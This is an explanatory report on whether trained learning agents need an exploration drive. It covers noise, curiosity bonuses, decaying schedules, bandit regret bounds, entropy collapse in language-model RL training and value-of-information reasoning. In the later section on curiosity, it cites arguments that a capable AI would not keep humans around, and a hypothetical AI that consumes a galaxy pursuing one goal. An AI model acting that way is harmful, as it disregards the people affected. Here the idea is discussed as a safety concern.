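# Do Capable Learners Need an Exploration Drive After Training Ends?

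## What exploration is, and what it means for training to end

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trying actions and getting back a number that grades the result. Researchers call the system the agent and the number the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells it which actions are right, so it has to find good ones by trying them, and some of what it tries will turn out badly.

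Choosing where to eat dinner is a common illustration of exploration. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) describe someone who moves to a new city and, after some trial and error, finds a favourite restaurant. Every evening this person can go back there or try somewhere else. Going back is exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. Trying somewhere else is exploration, which means choosing an action at least partly for what its result will reveal, or by a rule that has that effect. Someone who explores too much misses many good dinners, while someone who explores too little may never find the best restaurant in the city. Computer scientists have proposed many ways to balance the two, and none is best in every environment.

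Suppose a program picks the restaurant each evening instead of the diner, and its reward is a rating of the meal from 0 to 10. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, given what it has observed so far. A very simple policy would be to keep a table of each restaurant's average rating and pick the one with the highest average. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that choices that led to high reward become more likely.

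After training, developers usually freeze the agent's weights. Its choices can still change from day to day because they also depend on the network's input. For a language model, that input is the context, the text or history it can read while choosing its next output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. If the dining program's context includes a diary of past meals, Thursday's entry can change its choice on Friday. Improvement that comes from the context while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning.

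### Four things the phrase can mean

People who ask whether a trained system still explores may have any of four things in mind.

One is action noise, which is randomness added to the agent's choices regardless of what it knows. For example, the dining program might ignore its ratings one evening in ten and pick a restaurant at random. It would keep doing this even after a hundred visits to every restaurant in the city. When the action is a quantity, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, designers add a small random number to the policy's output. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes action noise as a simple and very common way to vary the data an agent learns from.

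Sampling temperature in language models closely resembles action noise. At each step the model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software draws one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring token almost every time.

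An exploration bonus, also called a curiosity reward or intrinsic reward, is extra reward that the designer gives the agent during training for novel or surprising results. The dining program might get three points on top of the meal's rating on its first visit to any restaurant, two on its second and one on its third. It will then learn to go to unfamiliar places even when it expects the food to be mediocre, because it gets the bonus however good the meal is. Unlike noise, a bonus steers the agent toward unfamiliar options. Morishita and Suzuki make the same distinction in human behaviour between random exploration, where choices become more variable, and directed exploration, which favours the options a person knows least about.

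Both can appear in a single equation. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and described each person's first free choice by

ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n.

Here ΔR is the difference between the average payouts seen so far on the two machines, ΔI indicates which machine would yield more information, b is a preference for one side, and n is random noise. The participant takes the right-hand machine when ΔQ is above zero. A measures how many points of reward a participant will give up for information, and the spread of n measures how noisy the choices are. Both were larger when participants had six choices left than when they had one.

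That dependence on the time remaining points to instrumental information-seeking, which is exploration undertaken only because the information should help with a goal. Suppose the favourite restaurant reliably earns a 7, and a new place is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 4, which one visit will settle. The new place's expected rating is 6.5, so with one evening left in town the program should go to the favourite. With two evenings left, going to the favourite twice gives 14. Trying the new place first gives 6.5 on average tonight and 8 on average tomorrow, when the program will return if the new place was a 9 and go to the favourite if it was a 4, for a total of 14.5. With n evenings left, trying the new place first gains n − 1.5 points on average. An agent that cares only about meal ratings and can do this calculation will therefore explore when it has two or more evenings left, without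 any special device to make it do so.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, give a more everyday example. A child playing repeated rounds of hide-and-seek looks in unfamiliar spots because knowing them will help her catch more friends in later rounds, and she doesn't have to like unfamiliar spots to do this.

Continued weight change differs from the other three because it happens after the action, once the result is known. A dining program that retrains its network every night on that evening's rating never reaches a final policy. Systems like this are in commercial use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model on users' responses, and they have the data for the next version an hour and a half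 to two hours after deploying the current one.

### How they come apart

The four often occur together in training, which is probably why people run them together afterwards. Each can occur alone.

A language model that writes a short story at high temperature chooses its words with more randomness, but it doesn't choose any of them to test something. Anthropic says a higher temperature encourages a model to "explore" rare or surprising words, which is true in the everyday sense of the word. If the exchange ends with the story, though, the model has no later choice that the result could inform. The same randomness could serve as exploration if, for instance, the model tried several approaches to a problem and could read in its context how each had turned out.

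Careful testing can be free of randomness. Consider a program that looks for a fault in a machine by replacing one part, leaving the rest alone and running the machine again. Given the same machine and the same history, it will always replace the same part. This is exploration, because the program acts in order to find something out, but an observer who doesn't know its rule could easily mistake its choices for noise. Wang and Wilson found that people's choices can be mistaken for noise in a similar way, though to a lesser degree. They gave each participant the same choice twice, some minutes apart and without telling them, and compared the answers. At least 14% of the variability that earlier models had counted as random depended on what the participant had seen. They give the example of a diner who avoids a restaurant after seeing an ex-partner go in. The diner has a definite reason, but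 a researcher who doesn't know about the ex-partner will record the choice as random.

A frozen model can also read a manual before it acts. If it is asked to operate unfamiliar software, it can open the documentation, find the relevant command and use it. The text enters the context and changes what the model does next, but the weights stay the same. When the session ends, the knowledge is lost unless it was saved in notes.

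A system that never explores can still keep changing its weights. If the dining program always goes to its favourite and retrains each night on the result, its estimate of the favourite will become very accurate, but it will learn nothing about the place across the road.

The effect of the bonus is easiest to see on the last evening in town. A program that seeks information only as a means has no reason to try the new restaurant then, because no later dinner could benefit, but one that still finds novelty rewarding in itself may go anyway. Some psychologists define human curiosity this way. *Metacognition of curiosity*, for example, treats it as a desire for non-instrumental information, which brings no immediate tangible benefit such as money or food. In this report, "exploration drive" means a standing tendency to explore that does not depend on exploration serving the agent's other goals.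 Action noise and an exploration bonus are two ways to build one.

### What stops and what carries on

For a classic reinforcement learning agent, training ends fairly sharply. OpenAI's teaching page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* gives a typical recipe for an algorithm of that name, which controls continuous quantities. By default, the agent takes its first 10,000 steps entirely at random, then follows its policy with random noise added to every action. Developers leave the noise out to test how well the policy performs. This requires no change to the network, because the noise was never part of it.

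The curiosity bonus usually ends with training as well, because in most designs reward matters only for adjusting the weights. Once the weights stop changing, nobody needs to compute the bonus or the ordinary reward, but both have shaped the policy that remains. Turning off the bonus therefore doesn't show whether the trained network still tends to investigate unfamiliar things. That depends on the weights, and finding out takes an experiment.

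The weight updates themselves stop in the pattern that Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix". They trace it from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that its developer froze for competition, to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most language models are also frozen in use, although their developers keep releasing new versions.

After training ends, a learner can still hold memory in its context, so in-context learning and the search for information can continue. Rentschler and Roberts trained a network purely to maximise reward, with no added bonus, on many short series of choices. At test time, it tended to vary its choices early in a new series and settle down later, provided its context was long enough to hold the earlier results. However, its training data came from random actions, which had already provided exploration during training.

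Language models normally keep some randomness after training because developers serve them with a sampling temperature. Users cannot always remove it. Anthropic's service rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a temperature other than the default, according to the model's *migration guide*. Anthropic also warns that models that accept a temperature of zero may still produce different outputs from identical inputs. This randomness isn't evidence of an exploration drive. A higher temperature makes phrasing more varied, but in most conversations nothing records which phrasing worked better.

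What counts as having stopped learning is also arguable. Behdin and colleagues grant that a context could be seen as part of the agent's changing internal state. On that view, a frozen model that reads its own history is still learning in a sense. They leave open whether a context of limited length can support exploration over a long deployment.

### A drive, or only the behaviour?

Nate Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that the word "curiosity" covers: something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution installed because it led to useful behaviour, and the useful behaviour itself. A system that has to cope with the world probably needs the behaviour, which means noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation. Soares argues that this doesn't settle what leads the system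 to behave that way. He makes an analogy with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee must avoid being hit by a truck. A fear of death would make it do so, but so would working out that it can't deliver the coffee if it is hit.

The question is whether competence after training requires a drive or only the behaviour that a drive produces. Competence here means doing well at the tasks a system meets in use, including some that its training did not cover. If the behaviour is enough, a capable dining program with its noise and bonus both set to zero should still try the new restaurant early in its stay and leave it alone on the last night. If a drive is necessary, the same program will keep going back to its old favourite. Some tasks require neither the drive nor the behaviour. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so it has nothing left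 to find out and further learning could not improve its results.

Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that a curiosity drive is needed early in training and can probably be switched off later. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that an agent must keep revising what it has learned. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton's view is supported by a formal literature, including *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by Abel and colleagues, which defines a class of problems where the best agents never stop learning. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes is talking about a motive and Sutton about continual learning. An agent could in principle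 keep changing its weights forever without finding novelty rewarding.

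## Reducing exploration during training: schedules and their guarantees

Designers often start training with a lot of exploration and reduce it as the agent's estimates improve. This is called annealing, and some of the mathematics behind it is older than modern machine learning. The mathematics shows how slowly exploration must decrease for the agent to still find the best action, and roughly how much reward the agent loses by exploring.

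### Random choices that become rarer

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). The agent keeps an average of the reward from each action so far. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest average. The dining program that ignored its ratings one evening in ten followed this rule with ε = 0.1. A decaying version lowers ε over time, for example in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the current choice.

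If ε falls too fast, the agent may never correct an early mistake. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) sets out two conditions, together called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every situation it keeps returning to, and the probability that it takes the greedy action must approach 1.

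A schedule of ε = 1/t meets both conditions. The expected number of random choices is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows without limit but very slowly. It is about 7.5 after a thousand choices and 14.4 after a million. The agent never stops exploring, but the share of its choices that are random shrinks towards zero. With ε = 1/t², the expected number of random choices stays below 1.65 however long the agent runs, so an agent that is still wrong after those few choices may stay wrong.

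Singh and colleagues proved that the SARSA algorithm converges to the best policy under a GLIE schedule. SARSA values each action by what follows when the agent keeps acting as usual, including its random choices, so those choices affect what the agent learns as well as what it does. They illustrate this with a world of three states, one of which has a penalized action. For an agent that makes no random choices, the best move from a neighbouring state is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If half of the agent's choices are random, it takes the penalized action often enough that the alternative becomes the better move, worth 58.8 compared with 58.6.

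If a designer trains such an agent with heavy noise and then removes the noise all at once at the end of training, the learned policy suits an agent that acts more randomly than this one now does. Lowering the noise gradually gives the agent time to revise its value estimates as its behaviour becomes less random.

Some learners have done well with no added exploration. Singh and colleagues mention the backgammon program TD-Gammon and systems for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work. In backgammon, the dice keep taking the program into positions it would not have chosen. A learner without such randomness can get stuck very early.

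### One bandit, a million choices

Suppose an agent must choose a million times between two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the better arm, so each pull of B adds 0.1 to its expected regret.

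A purely greedy agent pulls each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A returns 0 on its first pull and B returns 1. A's average is then zero, and B's can never fall to zero after a success, so the agent never pulls A again and loses about 100,000 over the million choices. With a 0.2 chance of this happening, the expected loss is about 20,000. The true figure is somewhat higher because the agent can also settle on B when both arms return the same reward on their first pulls.

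With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent makes about 100,000 random choices, and half of them are B. The loss is 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000, plus a little from early mistakes. This agent always recovers from a bad start, but its random choices keep adding to the loss at the same rate forever.

Now let ε be 1 for the first thousand choices and 1000/t after that. By the ten-thousandth choice the agent picks at random one time in ten, and by the millionth, one time in a thousand. Over the million choices, the expected number of random ones is about 1,000 + 1,000 × ln(1,000), or roughly 7,900. Half of them go to B, which reduces the expected total reward by about 395. The greedy choices add almost nothing to this loss, because after a thousand random choices B has the higher average reward in fewer than one run in a thousand.

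The figure of 1,000 comes from the schedule ε = cK/(d²t), which *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses. Here K is the number of arms, d is a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best, and c is a constant. With two arms, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the schedule is exactly 1000/t. The paper shows that regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of choices made, although the guarantee requires c to be greater than 5, slightly more than in this example.

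The difficulty is choosing d, because an agent that doesn't know which arm is better seldom knows by how much. Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 choices on seven bandit problems and found that a well-tuned schedule almost always did best, but no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven. When they set c too low, regret grew in proportion to time, much as it does for the greedy agent.

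Meeting the GLIE conditions does not solve this. Singh and colleagues prove that a schedule is GLIE if it sets the probability of a random choice to a constant below 1 divided by the number of visits to the current state. A bandit has only one state, so with a constant of 0.5 the agent would make about seven random choices in its first million. It will eventually settle on arm A, but that may well take more than a million choices.

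### The least a learner can lose

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how small the loss can be. They considered rules that do well on every bandit of a given kind, meaning that regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of choices. (The rule "always pull A" has no regret here, but it would be ruinous wherever B was better.) For two arms, they proved that the regret of such a rule after n choices is, in the long run, at least

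(gap / I) × ln n.

The gap is the difference between the arms' average payoffs, and I measures how easily the worse arm's results can be told apart from those of an arm as good as the best. For arms that pay 0 or 1,

I = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where p is the better arm's probability of paying and q is the worse arm's. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, I is about 0.0204. The bound is therefore about 4.90 × ln n, or 68 after a million choices, which corresponds to some 677 pulls of B. It holds only as n grows very large, so 68 is a guide and not an exact floor.

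The logarithm comes from the need to rule out bad luck. Suppose B's true average reward were slightly above 0.6, but B had been unlucky so far. The probability that k pulls of B would look like those of a 0.5 arm is roughly e^(−0.0204k), which is about one in a million after 677 pulls. An agent that gave up on B much sooner would run a larger risk of being wrong, and so of losing a little on nearly all of the million choices. When more choices remain, smaller doubts are worth removing, so each tenfold increase in the number of choices calls for about 113 more pulls of B.

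An agent can get logarithmic regret without any random choices. Auer and colleagues describe a rule called UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). At each step it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The second term grows slowly while an arm sits unused and shrinks when the agent pulls it, so sooner or later every arm gets another try. They prove that UCB1's regret on this bandit is at most about 1,106 after a million choices. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is higher than the 395 estimated for the decaying schedule, but UCB1 doesn't have to know the gap.

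UCB1 explores forever without adding noise to its actions. Its exploration is still built in, because it adds an exploration bonus even on the last choice, when it can no longer use what it learns.

The rules differ most in how their losses grow with time.

| Rule | Expected loss, 1 million choices | Expected loss, 10 million choices |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy after one pull of each arm | at least 20,000 | at least 200,000 |
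| ε fixed at 0.1 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| ε = min(1, 1000/t) | about 395 | about 511 |
| UCB1 (upper limit) | 1,106 | 1,290 |
| Lai and Robbins (long-run lower bound) | about 68 | about 79 |

### Stopping on the wrong option

In these calculations a reward in the distant future counts as much as one today. Economists usually assume that people discount the future, which weakens the case for exploring. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices and can find out only by charging them. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may stop experimenting and settle permanently on the less profitable price.

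A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose one option is known to pay 0.6 every time. The other is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.8, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.4. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, so always choosing the known option is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Let p be the agent's current probability that the uncertain option is good. Trying it once pays 0.4 + 0.4p on average. Even if that trial revealed for certain whether the option is good, later rewards would be worth 9 × (0.6 + 0.2p), for a total of 5.8 + 2.2p. This is more than 6 only if p is above 1/11. A failure is three times as likely from the bad version as from the good one, so three failures in a row lower p from 1/2 to 1/28, and the agent should give up on the option by then at the latest.

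A good option fails three times in a row with probability 0.008, so an optimal agent will abandon a good option at least eight times in a thousand. It will never go back, because choosing the known option gives it no information about the other one. A more patient agent, which values each reward at 99% of what it would be worth a step earlier, gives up after at most five failures, so it abandons a good option at least three times in ten thousand.

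The agent makes no mistake in these cases, because the expected benefit of another trial was smaller than the expected loss. A drive to keep trying would have helped in the unlucky cases but reduced the agent's average reward across all cases. An agent can therefore be competent by its own standard and still be permanently wrong about something. So when a capable agent has stopped testing an option, an observer can't conclude that the option is bad.

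### Bonuses that fade by themselves

With an exploration bonus, the agent learns from

total reward = task reward + β × novelty,

where β sets how much novelty counts. One simple measure of novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a given state. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The designer can leave β alone, and the bonus will still fade in any place the agent visits often.

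Counting visits is little use when the agent sees through a camera, because it almost never sees the same image twice. A common alternative is to reward surprise. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) train a second model alongside the policy to predict what the agent will observe after each action. The reward for an action is proportional to the error in that prediction. The same observations then improve the predictive model, so the reward for an action shrinks as the agent repeats it.

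They trained a simulated robot arm on this reward alone, with no task. It learned to push objects up slanted walls, lift cubes and balance them on their edges. As the arm repeated a behaviour such as lifting the red cube, the reward for it shrank, and the policy shifted to other behaviours and overwrote the old one. To test whether the skills were worth keeping, Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy at different points in training and used five of them as building blocks for learning to lift the red cube. The arm learned this about as quickly as it did with a hand-designed sequence of rewards. Curiosity was useful here because it produced skills that could be kept after the reward for them had faded.

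Surprise fades only where the agent can learn to predict the outcome. Suppose one button turns on a lamp and another displays the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The agent's model soon predicts the lamp perfectly, and its error falls to zero. Its best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep pressing the coin button indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the error, since the model can't learn to predict a fair coin any better than this.

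An exploration bonus can also slow learning before it has faded. MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* gives the example of the racing game Mario Kart. If the game rewards the agent for each coin it collects and each pipe it jumps over, an agent without curiosity learns well. A curious one learns slowly because it also dances around and visits every part of the screen. Curiosity helps a great deal when the agent finds out how well it did only at the end.

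Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong, Joni Pajarinen and Pulkit Agrawal built an algorithm that raises the weight on curiosity when the task's own reward gives too little guidance and lowers it when that reward is enough. A schedule that depends only on the time step t can't make this adjustment. In tests on more than 60 video games, the algorithm did well on both the games that are hard to explore and the easy ones, whereas earlier methods had done well on only one kind or the other. This result is evidence that a curiosity bonus can do harm where reward is plentiful. But it concerns how fast agents learn, and doesn't show how much curiosity remains in the policy after training.

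### Annealing that nobody scheduled

In language models, exploration can fall to almost nothing during training without anyone planning it. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the tokens in the successful solutions more likely. In the standard form of this training, exploration comes from random sampling, which makes the solutions differ.

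Researchers measure the remaining variety by entropy, which for a single token is −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, about 0.25 when their probabilities are 93% and 7%, and zero when only one token is possible. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with seven billion weights using GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type. Its average entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a slower decline in a single run of a search agent, from around 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The same explanation fits both declines. Training makes successful outputs more likely, so the model produces fewer alternatives for further training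 to reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises the probability of rare ones. In practice the tokens that lead to success are mostly ones the model already favoured, so the falls outweigh the rises throughout training. In runs where nobody intervened, they found that performance R followed entropy H closely:

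R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. On this account the model pays for better performance with entropy. When the entropy runs out, performance stops at b − a.

Unlike the schedules above, ordinary GRPO doesn't ensure that the model keeps trying an approach that has become unlikely. Under ε = 1000/t, the agent keeps returning to both arms, whichever has given more reward so far. Under GRPO, an unusual method that fails on its first few attempts can disappear, much as arm A does for the greedy agent.

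Learning eventually suffers. GRPO scores each solution by comparing its reward with its group's average. If all eight solutions to a problem are nearly identical and get the same reward, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *STARE* (2026) notes that this limits how long training can usefully continue, and that raising the sampling temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

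Several methods keep entropy up. Xu and colleagues total the changes that lower entropy and those that raise it in each batch of training data, then rescale the two so that they cancel. If the lowering changes total 3 and the raising ones total 1, for example, the method halves the lowering changes and multiplies the raising ones by 1.5. Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates on the small set of tokens that reduce entropy most. A summary of their work in the open-source training library verl, *Recipe* (2025), reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did. For a model with 32 billion weights, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

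These results suggest that a model can improve without losing variety. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by rewarding entropy whenever it fell below its level before training. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and passed those of a model whose entropy they had let collapse. The formula from Cui and colleagues therefore seems to apply only when nobody intervenes to maintain entropy. Jin and colleagues also found that collapse goes with overconfidence. After ordinary training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the difference between the two narrowed. This makes the model's confidence a weaker signal of when to try something else.

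But more entropy isn't always better. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy can be equally high for a model that knows many correct strategies and one that gives many different wrong answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models with three and seven billion weights. The methods that kept the most entropy were not consistently the most accurate. One of the six drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of a standard set of competition problems.

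Yu and colleagues then grouped only the correct solutions by mathematical strategy and converted each distribution into an effective number of strategies, e^H, where H is now the entropy over strategies. A model that uses two methods equally often has an effective number of 2, while one that uses them 90% and 10% of the time has about 1.4. This number fell in every trained model for which they could report it. They trained each model only once, and they describe the link between keeping strategies and solving more problems over many attempts as exploratory.

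Training can make a language model more accurate while reducing the variety of its correct responses, and both changes remain when its developers freeze the weights. This loss of variety can occur even if nobody sets an exploration parameter to zero, and the model's first-attempt accuracy may not reveal it.

### When exploration may go to zero

The guarantees for decaying exploration depend on the world staying the same. In the two-arm example, ε has fallen to 0.001 by the millionth choice. If B's average reward rose to 0.7 then, the learner's overall average for B would not overtake its average for A until roughly choice 2.7 billion, so a learner in a changing world needs some other rule.

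The guarantees also depend on having enough trials. Over only a thousand choices, an agent following the schedule 1000/t in effect tosses a coin every time and loses 50 on average, the same as an agent that learns nothing. The proof by Singh and colleagues has even stricter conditions. It assumes a finite number of states, a separate stored value for every action in each state, and an agent that returns to those states again and again. A language model seldom reads exactly the same text twice, so it has to generalize from similar cases, which the proof doesn't cover.

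Finally, the agent has to be able to recover from its mistakes. Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. This is true of a slot machine, where a bad pull loses one payoff and doesn't affect the next pull, but not of a robot that might drive off a ledge and be unable to get back.

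## Curiosity as an end and information-seeking as a means

The ε-greedy agent explores because a schedule makes it, and UCB1 explores because its formula favours arms it has seldom pulled. Neither rule considers whether the agent will have any use for what it finds out. Several people who write about the motives of future AI systems argue that a capable agent could work this out for itself, and that it would then need no built-in push to explore. The argument has four steps:

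1. To do well in a partly unknown world, an agent has to gather information about it.
2. A capable agent can recognise when information would serve its goal.
3. It will then gather that information without valuing it for its own sake.
4. Its designers can therefore remove the exploration drive once the agent is capable.

Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need a curiosity drive at the start of training, and calls this a "bootstrapping issue". A system that knows nothing about the world or itself can't work out that seeking information is useful, so its designers have to reward it for doing so. They may also have to steer its curiosity, because a system with only curiosity might look for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology.

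Later the system can do without that reward. Byrnes imagines an AI that already knows a great deal and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It looks for new information and surprising results because it has learned from experience that doing so leads to better solar cells. People do the same when they read a very boring book, even though their curiosity draws them elsewhere, because it will help with something they badly want to do.

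In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares separates curious behaviour from the enjoyment and the drive behind it. He is answering people who infer from an AI's need to investigate things that it will care about discovery. Some of them also hope that a curious AI would keep humans around as an interesting subject. Soares rejects that hope too, because keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

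*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that an intelligent mind need not delight in discovery. It can instead estimate how useful a piece of information would be and seek it for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call it a false dilemma to say that a mind must either delight in discovery or have no interest in learning and miss facts it needs.

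These claims differ in strength. In his post, Soares argues only that the behaviour doesn't imply the drive, and he allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like one. Byrnes thinks designers can probably switch the drive off. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think a superintelligence will most likely calculate what information is worth instead of feeling curious.

### When one trial is worth making

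Suppose an agent has a method that always gives a reward of 0.6. It could also try a new method, which has a 0.1 probability of always giving a reward of 1 and otherwise always gives 0. One trial of the new method will show which is the case.

On that trial the agent expects 0.1 instead of 0.6, so trying the new method costs 0.5. If the method works, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on every later use. If it fails, the agent goes back to the old method and loses nothing more. With n uses left, including the trial, the expected later gain is

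0.1 × 0.4 × (n − 1) = 0.04(n − 1).

This is the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than now. With n uses left, the trial is worth making when 0.04(n − 1) is more than 0.5, which is true when n is at least 14. With 14 uses left, trying the new method first gives 8.42 on average and staying with the old one gives 8.40. With 13 left, the figures are 7.78 and 7.80.

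This calculation contains no reward for novelty. An observer might call the agent curious at 14 uses and set in its ways at 13, although its goal is the same in both cases. If it has many untried methods, each with its own 0.1 chance of working, the threshold stays at 14. An agent with 20 uses left will try up to seven new methods in a row and, if they all fail, use the old one for the last 13. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same pattern on a larger scale, in an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying recipes without repeating any, then make the best recipe over and over with everything else it could reach.

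If the agent gets a one-off bonus of 0.3 for trying something new, it will make the trial when there are seven or more uses. At seven, it loses 0.26 on average by doing so, not counting the bonus. With 14 or more uses, it would make the trial even without the bonus. The bonus therefore makes an agent that can already do the calculation explore more only where exploring isn't worthwhile.

Many agents don't do the calculation. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) shows that common learning algorithms value an action as if the agent would never change its policy afterwards. Such an algorithm compares 0.1 per use for the new method with 0.6 for the old method and rejects the new one, even with a million uses left, when a trial would gain about 40,000 on average. A bonus of more than 0.5 for trying the new method would correct the mistake, and Lidayan and colleagues think exploration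 bonuses are so popular because they make this kind of correction.

The value of information also separates useful discoveries from useless ones. Lidayan and colleagues point out that an agent may learn a lot from watching a television, but the value is zero if none of it helps the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value because it leaves the agent less of the maze to search. Information has value only if the agent has further chances to act. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* that exploration is useful only because agents meet similar situations again, and that without retries the greedy choice is best.

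### Planning with beliefs

The same reasoning works for problems with many steps if the agent's beliefs count as part of its situation. Researchers call this the Bayes-adaptive formulation. An ordinary planner asks what it should do in a given place. A Bayes-adaptive planner asks what it should do in that place knowing what it knows, and it treats learning something as a move to a new state. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Kevin Murphy, the value of being in situation s with beliefs b is

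V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′)].

R is the immediate reward for action a, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The sum is over the possible next situations s′, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The formula accounts for exploration through b′, the beliefs the agent will hold after seeing the result. Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, the formula already includes the benefit of anything the agent can do better after learning from that result.

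In the example, the belief is the probability that the new method works. It starts at 0.1, and a trial moves it to 1 or 0. With 14 uses left, a trial has a 0.1 probability of leading to a state worth 14 in total and a 0.9 probability of leading to one worth 13 × 0.6 = 7.8, which averages 8.42, as before. The agent just takes the action with the highest value, and the best plan already includes the right amount of exploration.

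Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten there is something better on a neighbouring bush. Eating the weed gives a certain reward, and crawling to the bush uses energy. A caterpillar that cares enough about later meals should go and look, then stay there or come back depending on what it finds. One that discounts the future heavily should stay on the weed, even though it may permanently miss better food.

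"The right amount" also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If it gives the new method a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it needs 149 uses for a trial to be worth making. If it starts at zero, it will never try the method, so it will never get the evidence that would change its belief. *Emergent Exploration*, a blog post on how exploration can arise without a special term for it, makes this point about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI plans perfectly according to its beliefs, but it sometimes can't recover when those beliefs start out badly wrong.

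One remedy is Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. An agent that gives the new method a 0.01 chance of being better and has 100 uses left would then have a 63% chance of trying it, whereas the perfect planner never would. The sampler loses a little if 0.01 was the right figure, but it has a chance to find out if that figure was far too low. A mechanism that makes an agent explore more than its beliefs justify can therefore still be useful, because those beliefs may be wrong.

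### Worlds where curiosity doesn't pay

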